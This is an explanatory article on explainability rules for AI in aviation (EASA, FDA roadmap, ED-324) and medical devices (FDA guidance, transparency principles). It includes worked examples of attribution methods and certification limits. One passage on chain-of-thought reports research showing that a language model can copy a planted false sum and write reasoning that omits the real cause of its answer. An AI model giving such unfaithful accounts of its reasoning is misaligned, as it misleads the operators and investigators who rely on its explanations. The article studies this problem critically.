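# Explainability requirements for AI in aviation, medical devices, nuclear power and other safety-critical sectors, and the tradeoff with accuracy

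## What does it mean to explain an AI system, and to whom?

Explainability requirements are rules, standards and guidance under which the maker or user of an artificial intelligence (AI) system must be able to tell people why it behaves as it does. They matter most in safety-critical sectors such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where a wrong output can injure or kill. Many AI systems in these sectors use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting program, called a model, may perform very well even if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Regulators therefore have to decide how much explanation to demand, and some researchers hold that models people can understand are less accurate than other models.

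### The vocabulary

Transparency means giving people the information they need about a system's purpose, data, performance, limits and changes. Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell a person, in usable terms, why a system gave a particular output or behaves as it does. A system can easily be transparent without being explainable. For example, a manufacturer can publish a system's training data, error rates and every known limit, and still be unable to tell a doctor why a particular scan came back positive. Interpretability usually refers to whether a person can follow the workings of the model itself. Faithfulness means that an explanation correctly describes what the model computed.

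Official texts do not keep to these meanings or agree on others. The joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2025), acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term for whatever "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now under revision, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology instead distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in the system, from explainability, which concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Under the definition used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, a correct explanation that arrives too late does not qualify. EASA warned that the wording might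 change, and EASA (2026) has since put a new issue of the concept paper containing the definition out for comment. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, treats transparency as a transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder", according to its standard as quoted in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The standard also sets testable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

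Much of this disagreement is about labels, but two of the disputes affect what a developer would have to prove. One is whether an explanation must make its audience understand. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds no universally applicable definition and compares four rival ones. Some require the audience to understand, which a regulator could check only by testing people, while another requires only that the explanation contribute to understanding.

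Sources also disagree about whether an explanation has to be true. In a draft of the same specification, ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, an explanation may express a justification, which is information that would have been sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not it actually affected it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, make accuracy about the system's process a separate principle, so a system can offer explanations that people understand and still fail it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, go further and define explainability as the feasibility of getting faithful explanations. A system that gives a good reason for each output, but never used that reason, could satisfy the draft's wording but would fail their definition.

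Barez and colleagues also describe what faithfulness requires. Each stated reason must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasons, not on unstated ones. The explanation must include every critical cause. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but do not strictly require it, since a model can reason badly.

### Who needs the explanation

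Sources differ on who needs an explanation. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists users, regulators (including accident investigators), lawyers and ethicists, and society at large. EASA groups people by their role in aviation, and ISO/IEC include the "AI subject", the person the system affects. Four audiences matter most for safety regulation because each has a different decision to make.

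A certifier decides, before a system enters service, whether it is acceptably safe for a stated use. That takes evidence about which inputs drive the output across their whole range, where performance drops, and what biases the training data left behind. A certifier can take time over technical material and will want a lot of it. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens when it is missing. The study interviewed ten engineers from regulated industries, including aerospace, cars and medical devices, about AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. Nine complained that the outputs came without reasons. One described a diagram that left out interactions between a braking system and its central controller, with no sign that anything was missing. Teams checked the diagrams by hand against the original requirements,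 in some cases for weeks, and one engineer's team kept the outputs from outside stakeholders because it could not explain them. The sample was small and recruited through LinkedIn, and these tools help to design systems rather than run inside them. Still, a certifier would face the same extra work, since somebody has to reconstruct the missing link between requirement and result.

An operator, such as a pilot, a nurse or a control-room technician, has to decide whether to act on an output, check it or override it, perhaps within seconds. Detail can hinder that decision. Phillips and colleagues use the example of a tornado warning, which tells people to take action but barely explains why forecasters issued it. That is about the right amount of explanation for someone who has to reach shelter, though it describes the forecast poorly.

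The affected person is the patient, the passenger or the neighbour of a nuclear plant, who may never see the system. This person needs enough explanation in everyday language to consent to a decision, contest it or seek a remedy when it goes wrong.

An accident investigator has to establish what caused a particular output and whether it could happen again. That requires recorded data and a faithful explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) argues that forensic and compliance work needs explanations drawn from the process that actually produced the decision. Such work also needs an account of how training led to the error. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, for example, the people in charge will want to know where else it will make the same mistake. For the ordinary user of a service robot, the paper suggests that a plausible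 explanation may serve better than a true one. That is hard to apply to a cockpit or a control room, where an operator given a plausible but false reason may check the wrong instrument. Sheh and Monteath also note that the end user may be unable to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

### Why a trained model cannot be traced

Conventional safety software raises this problem far less, because engineers can trace its code to its requirements. For a pump in a cooling circuit, a requirement might be to sound the alarm when vibration stays above 0.8 for ten seconds. A programmer writes a few lines that do this, a reviewer matches them to the requirement, and a tester confirms that they work. The reviewer can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements.

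A trained model has no such lines. Its engineers supply thousands of recordings labelled "healthy" or "failing", and the training procedure adjusts numbers in the model, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. Nobody wrote the rule, and in a large neural network no single weight among the millions corresponds to a requirement. Sheh and Monteath observe that a printout of all the weights would be neither understandable nor efficient enough to use. EASA accepts that requirements-based assurance still works for the system as a whole but needs significant changes for the learned parts, where the evidence has to come from the data, the training process and performance on inputs that were not in the training data.

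Because engineers cannot fully trace how such a model reaches its outputs, they measure how well it performs. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs are right on test data. Recall is the share of real cases, such as real faults, that the model detects. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pump recordings, ten of them from failing pumps. A model that never sounds the alarm is right 990 times, so it has an accuracy of 99% and a recall of zero. A model that catches nine of the ten faults but raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 96.9% and a recall of 90%. Most plant operators would want the second model, even though it is less accurate. NIST recommends that developers look at false positives and false negatives, and pair any accuracy figure with a test set that represents real conditions of use.

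### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Developers can build an inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a points score, whose workings a person can follow and which therefore serves as its own explanation. Or they can use a black-box model, whose path from input to output a person cannot follow, and apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of what it does.

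A very small model makes the difference visible. Let a pump's alarm score be

score = 0.2 + 0.5 × vibration + 0.3 × temperature

with both readings on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the alarm sound when the score is above 0.6. Today vibration is 1.0 and temperature is 0.5, so the score is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.85 and the alarm sounds. Anyone can check this, and can work out in advance what the alarm will do at other readings. Being readable does not make the formula traceable, though. If a training procedure chose the weights 0.5 and 0.3, the reason for those numbers lies in the data and not in any requirement. Readability also runs out with size. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to grasp it, even with every weight on view.

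**Feature attribution** divides an output among the inputs. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP, the subject of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows from game theory a rule for sharing out a team's winnings. The rule considers every order in which the team could assemble, and pays each player the average of what that player adds on joining. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. For a weighted sum whose inputs vary independently, the calculation shrinks to

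contribution = weight × (reading − average reading)

If the pump's average readings are 0.4 for vibration and 0.5 for temperature, vibration contributes 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.30 and temperature contributes 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, as *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020) shows for linear models in general.

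Temperature's contribution is zero because it adds 0.15 to the score both today and on an average day, so it doesn't explain why today is different. If the baseline were instead a cold pump at 0.1, temperature would contribute 0.12. An operator who sees the contributions without the baseline can easily misread them. The independence assumption would also need checking on a real pump, since a failing bearing may well vibrate and heat up at the same time.

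LIME asks how the model behaves close to one prediction. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, the method makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives the copies most like the original the most weight. It then fits a simple model g to the black-box model f by making the sum of

closeness × (f's output − g's output)²

as small as possible, with a cap on how many inputs g may use. Fitted directly to the pump's readings, g would just return the weights 0.5 and 0.3, because the pump formula is already a straight line. With a black-box model the fit holds only near the case in hand, and an input that matters there may not matter elsewhere.

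In their example, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, so a certifier who saw only that figure would have had little reason to object. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

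**Saliency maps** do a similar job for images, colouring each pixel by how much it contributed to the classification. On a chest X-ray, the map might highlight a patch of the left lung, showing a radiologist which area influenced the result. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the map identifies the attributes the model used but not how it used them.

**Counterfactuals** describe the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. With temperature at 0.5, the pump's score falls to the threshold of 0.6 when vibration falls to 0.5, so the explanation would be "the alarm would not have sounded had vibration been 0.5". Changing the temperature alone would not have prevented the alarm, since even a reading of 0 leaves the score at 0.7. Counterfactuals suit affected people because they require no knowledge of the model, and they suit manufacturers because they need not reveal how the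 model works. However, they explain what would have prevented the alarm, which may not fix the pump. For example, a technician could satisfy this counterfactual by loosening the vibration sensor until it reads 0.5, without repairing the pump.

**Written reasoning** is the newest of these techniques and fits neither route neatly. A language model, which generates text, can write out intermediate steps before its answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. Given a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, it might work out that the third side is 13 cm and add the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. The explanation is more of the model's own output, and no separate tool has examined the computation. Barez and colleagues use the same triangle to show that the written steps can leave out the real cause of an answer. If the question includes the false sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model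 may copy it and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. Researchers disagree about how much such an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Developers already rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought with the help of a language model, and found that 21.7% based a central claim on the written steps as an account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

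## What do aviation regulators require?

Aviation regulators have written a lot about explainability, but very little of it is binding. EASA, which certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU, has a concept paper and a proposed set of specifications. It can impose the paper's objectives on individual aircraft projects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a roadmap. A joint industry standard that should supply much of the technical method is still a draft.

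### What is binding in Europe

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA wrote it to show applicants early on what the agency might expect. The agency calls the contents "a first set of usable objectives" rather than definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval.

EASA can still make such objectives binding in a particular project. When the existing certification rules do not cover a novel feature, it writes a special condition that the applicant must meet to get the certificate. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is one such condition. EASA wrote it after receiving a proposal to build a deep neural network into an aircraft system and concluding that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. The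 condition requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper, from December 2021. That issue dealt only with AI that assists people, so the condition does not cover systems that act on their own. It also applies to aircraft, not ground equipment. Everywhere else the ordinary aviation rules apply, and those were written for traceable software.

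NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025, would replace this project-by-project approach with general specifications. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, starts from the concept paper's second issue. The agency first writes a generic framework, with guidance and "acceptable means of compliance", which are ways of meeting a requirement that it recognises in advance. It then adapts the rules of each branch of aviation, including airworthiness, flight operations, controller licensing and air traffic management. NPA 2025-07 is the generic part, and it responds to the EU AI Act, whose Article 108 amends aviation's basic law. EASA told Halldale, the trade publisher of *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal would link the framework to existing aviation regulations, so until then the framework is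 not connected to the rules that airlines and air traffic services work under.

The consultation on the first proposal lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), and AIN expected the second proposal in 2026. Neither process had visibly finished by autumn 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and listed no successor. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* had no second AI proposal among its entries up to 28 April 2026, although EASA lists closed consultations with selected parties separately. On 10 September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was "moving toward domain-specific requirements", which the second proposal is meant to set. A delay into 2027 would still fit EASA's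 plan, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current rulemaking phase running from 2024 to 2027.

### How duties grow with authority and with danger

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do and how much they leave to a person. The main levels below come from EASA's conference paper. The sublevels and examples for Levels 1 and 2 come from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of NPA 2025-07 on the drone-regulation blog 120magl. Those for Level 3 come from Halldale's interview with a flight school's head of training.

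| Level | What the AI does | Example | In the scope of NPA 2025-07? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | | No |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person receives | Enhanced weather radar | Yes |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Route suggestions | Yes |
| 2A | Takes directed automatic decisions under supervision | Autopilot adjustments | Yes |
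| 2B | Collaborates with a person who oversees it | Handling several air traffic tasks | Yes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, though a person can override it | | No |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | | No |

The demands on an explanation grow as the level rises. A pilot using an enhanced weather radar mainly needs to know where it is unreliable, while a pilot given a suggested route also needs a reason to take or refuse it. At Level 2 the system may already be acting, so the explanation has to come early enough for the person to step in. The proposal's article on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, accordingly groups explainability with shared situational awareness, the division of tasks between person and machine, and error handling, 120magl reports. At Level 3 the user may be remote or absent, as EASA notes in announcing the proposed third issue of its concept paper. Explanations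 would then mostly serve the people who examine the system before or after the flight.

The same training head, Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. Those dates seem inconsistent with a proposal that already includes rules for Level 2.

Under DS.AI.130, as 120magl describes it, the developer separately rates the safety impact of each hazard from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact) and estimates how often the hazard could occur. These determine an assurance level between AL2 and AL6, which sets how much evidence the developer must produce. For example, an automated taxiing system with an H3 hazard might need AL3, including rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

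EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A developer can therefore sometimes avoid demanding qualification requirements by adding an independent check, whether or not anyone can explain the tool.

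The proposal offers no route to approval for systems whose failure could be catastrophic or systems that keep learning in service. It also excludes hybrid AI (machine learning combined with explicit rules or logic) where the safety impact is high, and AI verification tools that have no independent human check. EASA told Halldale that the limit on criticality is an initial one. For now, even a very good explanation of a neural network's behaviour would not get it approved for a function where its failure could bring down the aircraft.

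### Two kinds of explainability

EASA distinguishes operational explainability, which gives the system's users explanations in time to act, from development and post-operations explainability, which serves developers, certifiers and accident investigators. The 2022 special condition treated explainability as one of four building blocks of trustworthy AI, next to learning assurance. The second issue of the concept paper put operational explainability in the chapter on human factors, and development and post-operations explainability in the chapter on AI assurance. This makes sense because the only way to judge an explanation for pilots is by how they use it, whereas an explanation for engineers is part of the technical evidence.

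The agency defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with the right level of detail and at the right time, about how an application produces its results. An explanation can fail on any one of these counts:

- **Content.** A pilot cannot use a list of network weights, so the information has to be in terms the user understands. It also has to be reliable, which rules out a clear explanation that misdescribes what the system did.
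- **Relevance.** The explanation should help the user judge this output. A correct account of the training method would not help a pilot decide whether to accept a diversion.
- **Level of detail.** An engineer investigating a fault may want every input, while a pilot on final approach may have time for a few words.
- **Timing.** The explanation has to come before the decision, and with enough time left to choose something else.

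Users also need to know when the system has left the conditions it was built for. EASA told Halldale that the proposal covers how systems behave on data from outside their intended operating domain, and that operators must understand a system's limits so that they can intervene safely. A warning that a system is outside its domain may be more useful than an explanation of any single output, because the system's measured accuracy may no longer hold there and an explanation could make a bad output more convincing. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also told Halldale that a system at the edge of its domain may stop answering, or invent a solution without telling the user.

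NPA 2025-07 keeps much of the concept paper's substance, including its coverage of Levels 1 and 2 and its provisions on operational explainability. But it would give applicants numbered specifications, with a documented compliance process under DS.AI.040, instead of objectives to work towards.

### Learning assurance

The second issue of the concept paper devotes about eight pages to each kind of explainability and 38 to learning assurance, which is the evidence about data, training and testing that shows a model will do its job under stated conditions. This evidence compensates for the missing link between requirement and code.

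The developer first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model must work. For a camera that finds the runway, these might include visibility, sun angle, distance and type of runway. The training, validation and test data must represent those conditions, and the developer has to keep the data sets independent, trace their origin and control the quality of the labels, as EASA explained to Halldale. After training, the developer tests whether the model generalises to new data and withstands small disturbances. The model then stays frozen, and any later update goes through a documented change process. The operator monitors the model in service for falling performance.

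*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA as requiring evidence that no safety gaps exist inside the operational design domain. The agency suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each one holds and how stable the model is there. Covering the whole domain this way gets harder as conditions are added. Three conditions with ten bands each produce 10³ = 1,000 boxes, while twelve produce 10¹², or a trillion, most of which will hold no data. The developer then has to argue that the empty boxes represent impossible combinations of conditions, or that the model behaves smoothly between the boxes that hold data.

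Developers may also struggle to translate a description of the operation into a description of the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on this step, or on keeping the system's domain traceable to that of its neural network. An error here could pass every later test, because the tests would cover the wrong domain.

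Testing also has a statistical limit. Aviation regulators call a failure extremely improbable if it occurs less than once in a billion operating hours. If failures occurred at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be e^(−T/1,000,000,000), which falls to 5% when T is about three billion. A developer relying on testing alone would therefore need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on a single system, to show the required rate with 95% confidence. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing with evidence from their control over the design. They have much less of this evidence for a neural network, which is a good reason to keep such networks out of functions whose failure would be catastrophic for now.

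Learning assurance also shows how often a model is right, but not why. More test data from the same source would not have exposed the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Development explainability can catch that kind of fault. Some uncertainty will remain, and the special condition lists "mitigation of residual risk" in the AI black box among the challenges the guidance has to address. This could mean using a simple independent monitor or a conventional system that takes over.

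The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that black-box systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other system. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks, because those standards depend on tracing software to requirements. EASA requires the same level of safety but accepts different evidence for it. The pilots' objection is strongest in rare conditions with little data, where learning assurance is weakest, and less convincing for a low-impact tool whose output someone else checks.

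### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, sets out principles and planned work, but no objectives that an applicant has to meet. It distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train and freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service and therefore needs a different kind of assurance. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience from them, and it wants developers to treat AI as a tool, with responsibility staying with people. EASA agrees on frozen models and gradual introduction. However, the roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's explainability objectives, so an American applicant has much less written guidance on what a pilot should see. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) draws on both agencies' work and concludes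 that technical performance is not enough without explainability, traceability and a predictable fallback, among other things.

Both agencies look to industry for detailed methods. The main candidate is a draft standard from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The draft was open for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides for an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026. They missed that date, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The title has also changed, from a "process standard" for development and "certification approval" to "development and assurance considerations" for machine learning.

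The delay affects EASA's guidance because the agency planned to draw partly on this standard to complete its anticipated means of compliance. Developers who use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, will wait longer. EUROCAE aims to finish analysing what the standard lacks for them by June 2027.

### A worked case: resolving a conflict between two aircraft

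EASA lists conflict detection and resolution among the air traffic uses of AI. Suppose two airliners are flying straight towards each other at the same altitude, 80 nautical miles apart, each at 450 knots. They will breach a 5-mile separation limit in 5 minutes. The AI proposes that one turn right by 15 degrees. The controller decides whether to give the instruction, so the system is at Level 1B. If the software sent the instruction itself under the controller's supervision, the same model would be at Level 2A.

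The controller has less than five minutes. With equal speeds and an instant turn, the geometry gives

closest approach = distance when the turn starts × sin(7.5°) ≈ 0.13 × distance

A turn at 80 miles leaves a gap of about 10 miles. To keep a gap of 5 miles, the aircraft has to turn before the distance falls to about 38 miles, which happens after 2.8 minutes. If giving the instruction, hearing the pilot read it back and starting the turn take 45 seconds, the controller has about two minutes to judge the proposal while also handling everything else on the screen.

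A useful display would show the controller which two aircraft are involved, the predicted gap between them with and without the turn, and when the turn would no longer be enough. If the AI chose a right turn because a third aircraft is on the left, the display should show that aircraft too. More detail could be one click away. If a thunderstorm has closed half the sector and the training data contained nothing similar, the controller needs an immediate warning and training in what to do next. 120magl uses a similar case to illustrate DS.AI.170: the assistant must explain its reasoning clearly, and the controller must be able to override it instantly.

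Most of this display does not depend on the model's inner workings. A separate program can calculate the gaps from the flight paths, and the controller can trust that calculation even if the neural network is opaque. The calculation shows that the turn is safe, but it may not show why the network chose it, which EASA's definition of explainability seems to require. For a controller with two minutes, an independently checked justification is arguably more useful than the network's real reason, but an investigator would need both.

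EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations. For this tool, the record should include the radar data and other inputs, the model version, the proposal and any alternatives with their scores, the explanation on the screen, any range warning, and what the controller did and when. If the two aircraft come too close, investigators could then tell whether the radar data was wrong, the proposal was poor or came too late, or the display misled the controller.

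The certifier needs a statement of the tool's purpose and limits, a risk assessment, and the learning assurance evidence. That evidence will be hard to assemble. Describing two aircraft by two position coordinates, altitude, speed, heading and rate of climb each already gives twelve conditions and the trillion boxes of the earlier calculation, before anyone adds wind or a third aircraft. Using relative positions would reduce the number of boxes, but the developer would have to show that nothing important depends on absolute positions. EASA also suggests asking whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Trials with working controllers, including some in which the AI is wrong, would be the natural way to test whether the role is realistic.

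The legal position of such a tool is unsettled. The 2022 special condition does not cover it because it is ground equipment. EASA intends to amend the air traffic rules as part of the work that begins with the second proposal. NPA 2025-07 does not yet cover tools that use reinforcement learning, according to 120magl, because the current text concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning. Only the proposed third issue of the concept paper addresses reinforcement learning, and EASA closed comments on that issue in August 2026.

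Researchers have nevertheless tried reinforcement learning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft across a flat grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles, around a circular no-fly zone with a 5-mile radius. At each step the network scored three options (turn left by 5 degrees, go straight, turn right by 5 degrees) and chose the one with the highest score. In the paper's sample flight, the aircraft reached its target without entering the zone.

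To explain the network's choices, Mehmeti and colleagues measured how much the highest score would change if each input changed slightly, and showed the results as bar charts. The bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to the zone. After that, the bar for the distance to the target was the largest. They take this as a sign that the main influence on the network's choices shifted from safety to reaching the goal.

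The charts support a weaker conclusion. In the set-up described, the zone has one fixed centre, so the network could not learn what happens when the zone moves. A tall bar for the zone's coordinates therefore shows how the network would react to a change that never occurred in training. The method also tracks only the winning score, while a controller wants to know why left scored higher than right. Suppose the scores are 60 for left, 58 for straight on and 40 for right, and a closer target would raise all three by ten. The target would then get a tall bar even though it did not affect the choice.

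The study uses one aircraft and a fixed obstacle, so it does not test conflict resolution between aircraft, and it describes no trial with controllers. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add counterfactual explanations. These would suit the two-minute decision better because the controller could see how close the aircraft would have come if it had turned left.

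## What do medical device regulators require?

Medical device regulators ask manufacturers for a lot of information about an AI system, but rarely for the reason behind a particular output. In the US and the UK, most of their publications on the subject are guidance, principles or recommendations. The binding law covers medical devices in general and requires, for example, instructions that let a doctor use the device safely. US law comes closest to addressing explainability in a provision that exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its advice.

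### The 2024 transparency principles

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on principles for devices that use machine learning. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) defines transparency as how clearly the relevant audiences receive appropriate information about a device. That information includes the device's "logic", meaning how it reached an output or the basis for a decision. The regulators treat explainability as one aspect of transparency, whereas EASA sets separate objectives for it.

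The principles cover six questions. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary product that marks suspected fractures on X-rays.

| Question | What the regulators suggest | Fracture software |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Inform users, patients, and those who make decisions about the device, such as administrators and payers | Radiologists, patients and the hospital's buyers |
| Why? | Support safe use, control risks, and help people find errors and bias | A radiologist who knows that the software misses hairline fractures can look harder for them |
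| What? | Describe purpose, place in the workflow, performance, risks, development, limits and, when available, logic | Error rates, and the fact that the training data included few children |
| Where? | Use the whole user interface, including training, packaging and alarms | A warning on the screen as well as in the manual |
| When? | Inform people before purchase, during use and after updates, with prompts at high-risk steps | The warning appears when the patient is a child |
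| How? | Design with users, and fit the detail and order to the audience | Radiologists try out the screens before release |

The regulators consider it valuable to provide the logic "when this information is available and easily understood". The manufacturer of a large neural network may find that neither condition holds, in which case it can omit the logic and still follow the principles. The second condition could also favour a simple explanation over a faithful one, since the regulators do not ask manufacturers, under any of the six headings, to test whether the stated logic matches what the model computed. The regulators offer all of this as "considerations" rather than requirements.

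### FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA (2025) applied the same thinking to the documents that a manufacturer submits before selling a device. The agency issued this draft guidance on 7 January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of FDA's top priorities for the following 12 months.

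Even the final version will not bind anyone by itself, because "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation. It will still matter a great deal in practice, because manufacturers need FDA's authorisation for the devices it covers and reviewers can ask for more information if a submission leaves something out. Its labelling recommendations also describe one way to satisfy binding labelling rules.

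Under the draft, the label should state that the device uses AI and explain how. It should describe the model's inputs, what its output means, how much it automates, its general architecture, the data used to develop and test it, its performance and its known limitations. For example, when the model suggests a rare form of a disease, the doctor should know if the training data contained only a few patients with it.

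None of these items explains why the software produced a particular output. If the manufacturer adds a visualisation to give the output context, the label should explain it. The submission should also describe how any display that users can switch on or off, such as a heatmap, might affect their decisions. The manufacturer of the fracture software would therefore have to explain a saliency map if it offered one, but it would not have to offer one.

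**Performance by subgroup.** FDA wants performance figures with confidence intervals, broken down by characteristics such as age, sex, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment. Suppose the fracture software finds 907 of 1,000 fractures in the test data, a recall (or sensitivity) of 90.7%. It finds 837 of 900, or 93%, among patients under 80, but only 70 of 100 among patients 80 and older. A hospital with many elderly patients needs that 70% figure much more than the overall one. The 95% confidence interval for the older group runs from roughly 60% to 79%. If the test had included only ten fractures in that group and the software had found seven, the interval would run from about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to be of much use.

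Subgroup figures can also reveal some of the faults that people hope explanations will catch. If a model has learned to recognise one hospital's X-ray machine instead of fractures, it should perform worse on images from other machines. The figures would not show why, and they would not reveal the fault if every hospital in the test used the same machine.

A model card is a short, structured summary of a model's purpose, users and evidence. FDA suggests putting one in the label but does not require it, and its draft guidance includes a sample format and a completed example. A card would make devices easier to compare, but it describes the model as a whole, so it would be the same for every patient.

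**Usability evidence.** The draft also covers explainability as part of risk management. FDA warns that users may not easily understand the logic behind an output, and treats missing or unclear information as a hazard that the manufacturer should assess and control. The assessment should cover "knowledge tasks", such as interpreting a result, as well as physical tasks. If the manufacturer relies on a screen message to control a risk, it needs evidence that the message works, and FDA suggests usability evaluation as a way to get it. The maker of the fracture software could give radiologists some X-rays of children and see whether they notice the warning and search the image themselves.

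A usability test shows what people do with an explanation, but not whether the explanation is faithful.

A medical device can reach the market even if its AI is opaque. Under the US 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA accepts that an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if, among other conditions, the intended use is the same and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

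### What authorised devices disclose

Manufacturers have disclosed little of this information in the public summaries that accompany FDA's decisions. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices authorised up to December 2024 on a 17-point scale covering the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance metric, and nearly half reported no clinical study. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after 2021, when the US, Canadian and UK regulators published the principles of good machine learning practice on which the later transparency principles build.

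*A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined what was reported about test subjects for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported the subjects' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report their ages. For most of these devices, an outsider could not attempt the comparison between younger and older patients in the fracture example.

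Both audits examined public documents, so manufacturers may have given FDA or hospitals some of the missing information privately. The audits also cover devices authorised before the January 2025 draft, so they can't show whether the draft improves disclosure. They suggest that general principles had little effect on what manufacturers published. Manufacturers would publish much of the missing information if they followed FDA's completed example of a model card, which is part of a public summary.

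### The exemption for advice that a clinician can check

Congress created a different incentive in 2016, when it exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is not a medical device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from diagnostic equipment.
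- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

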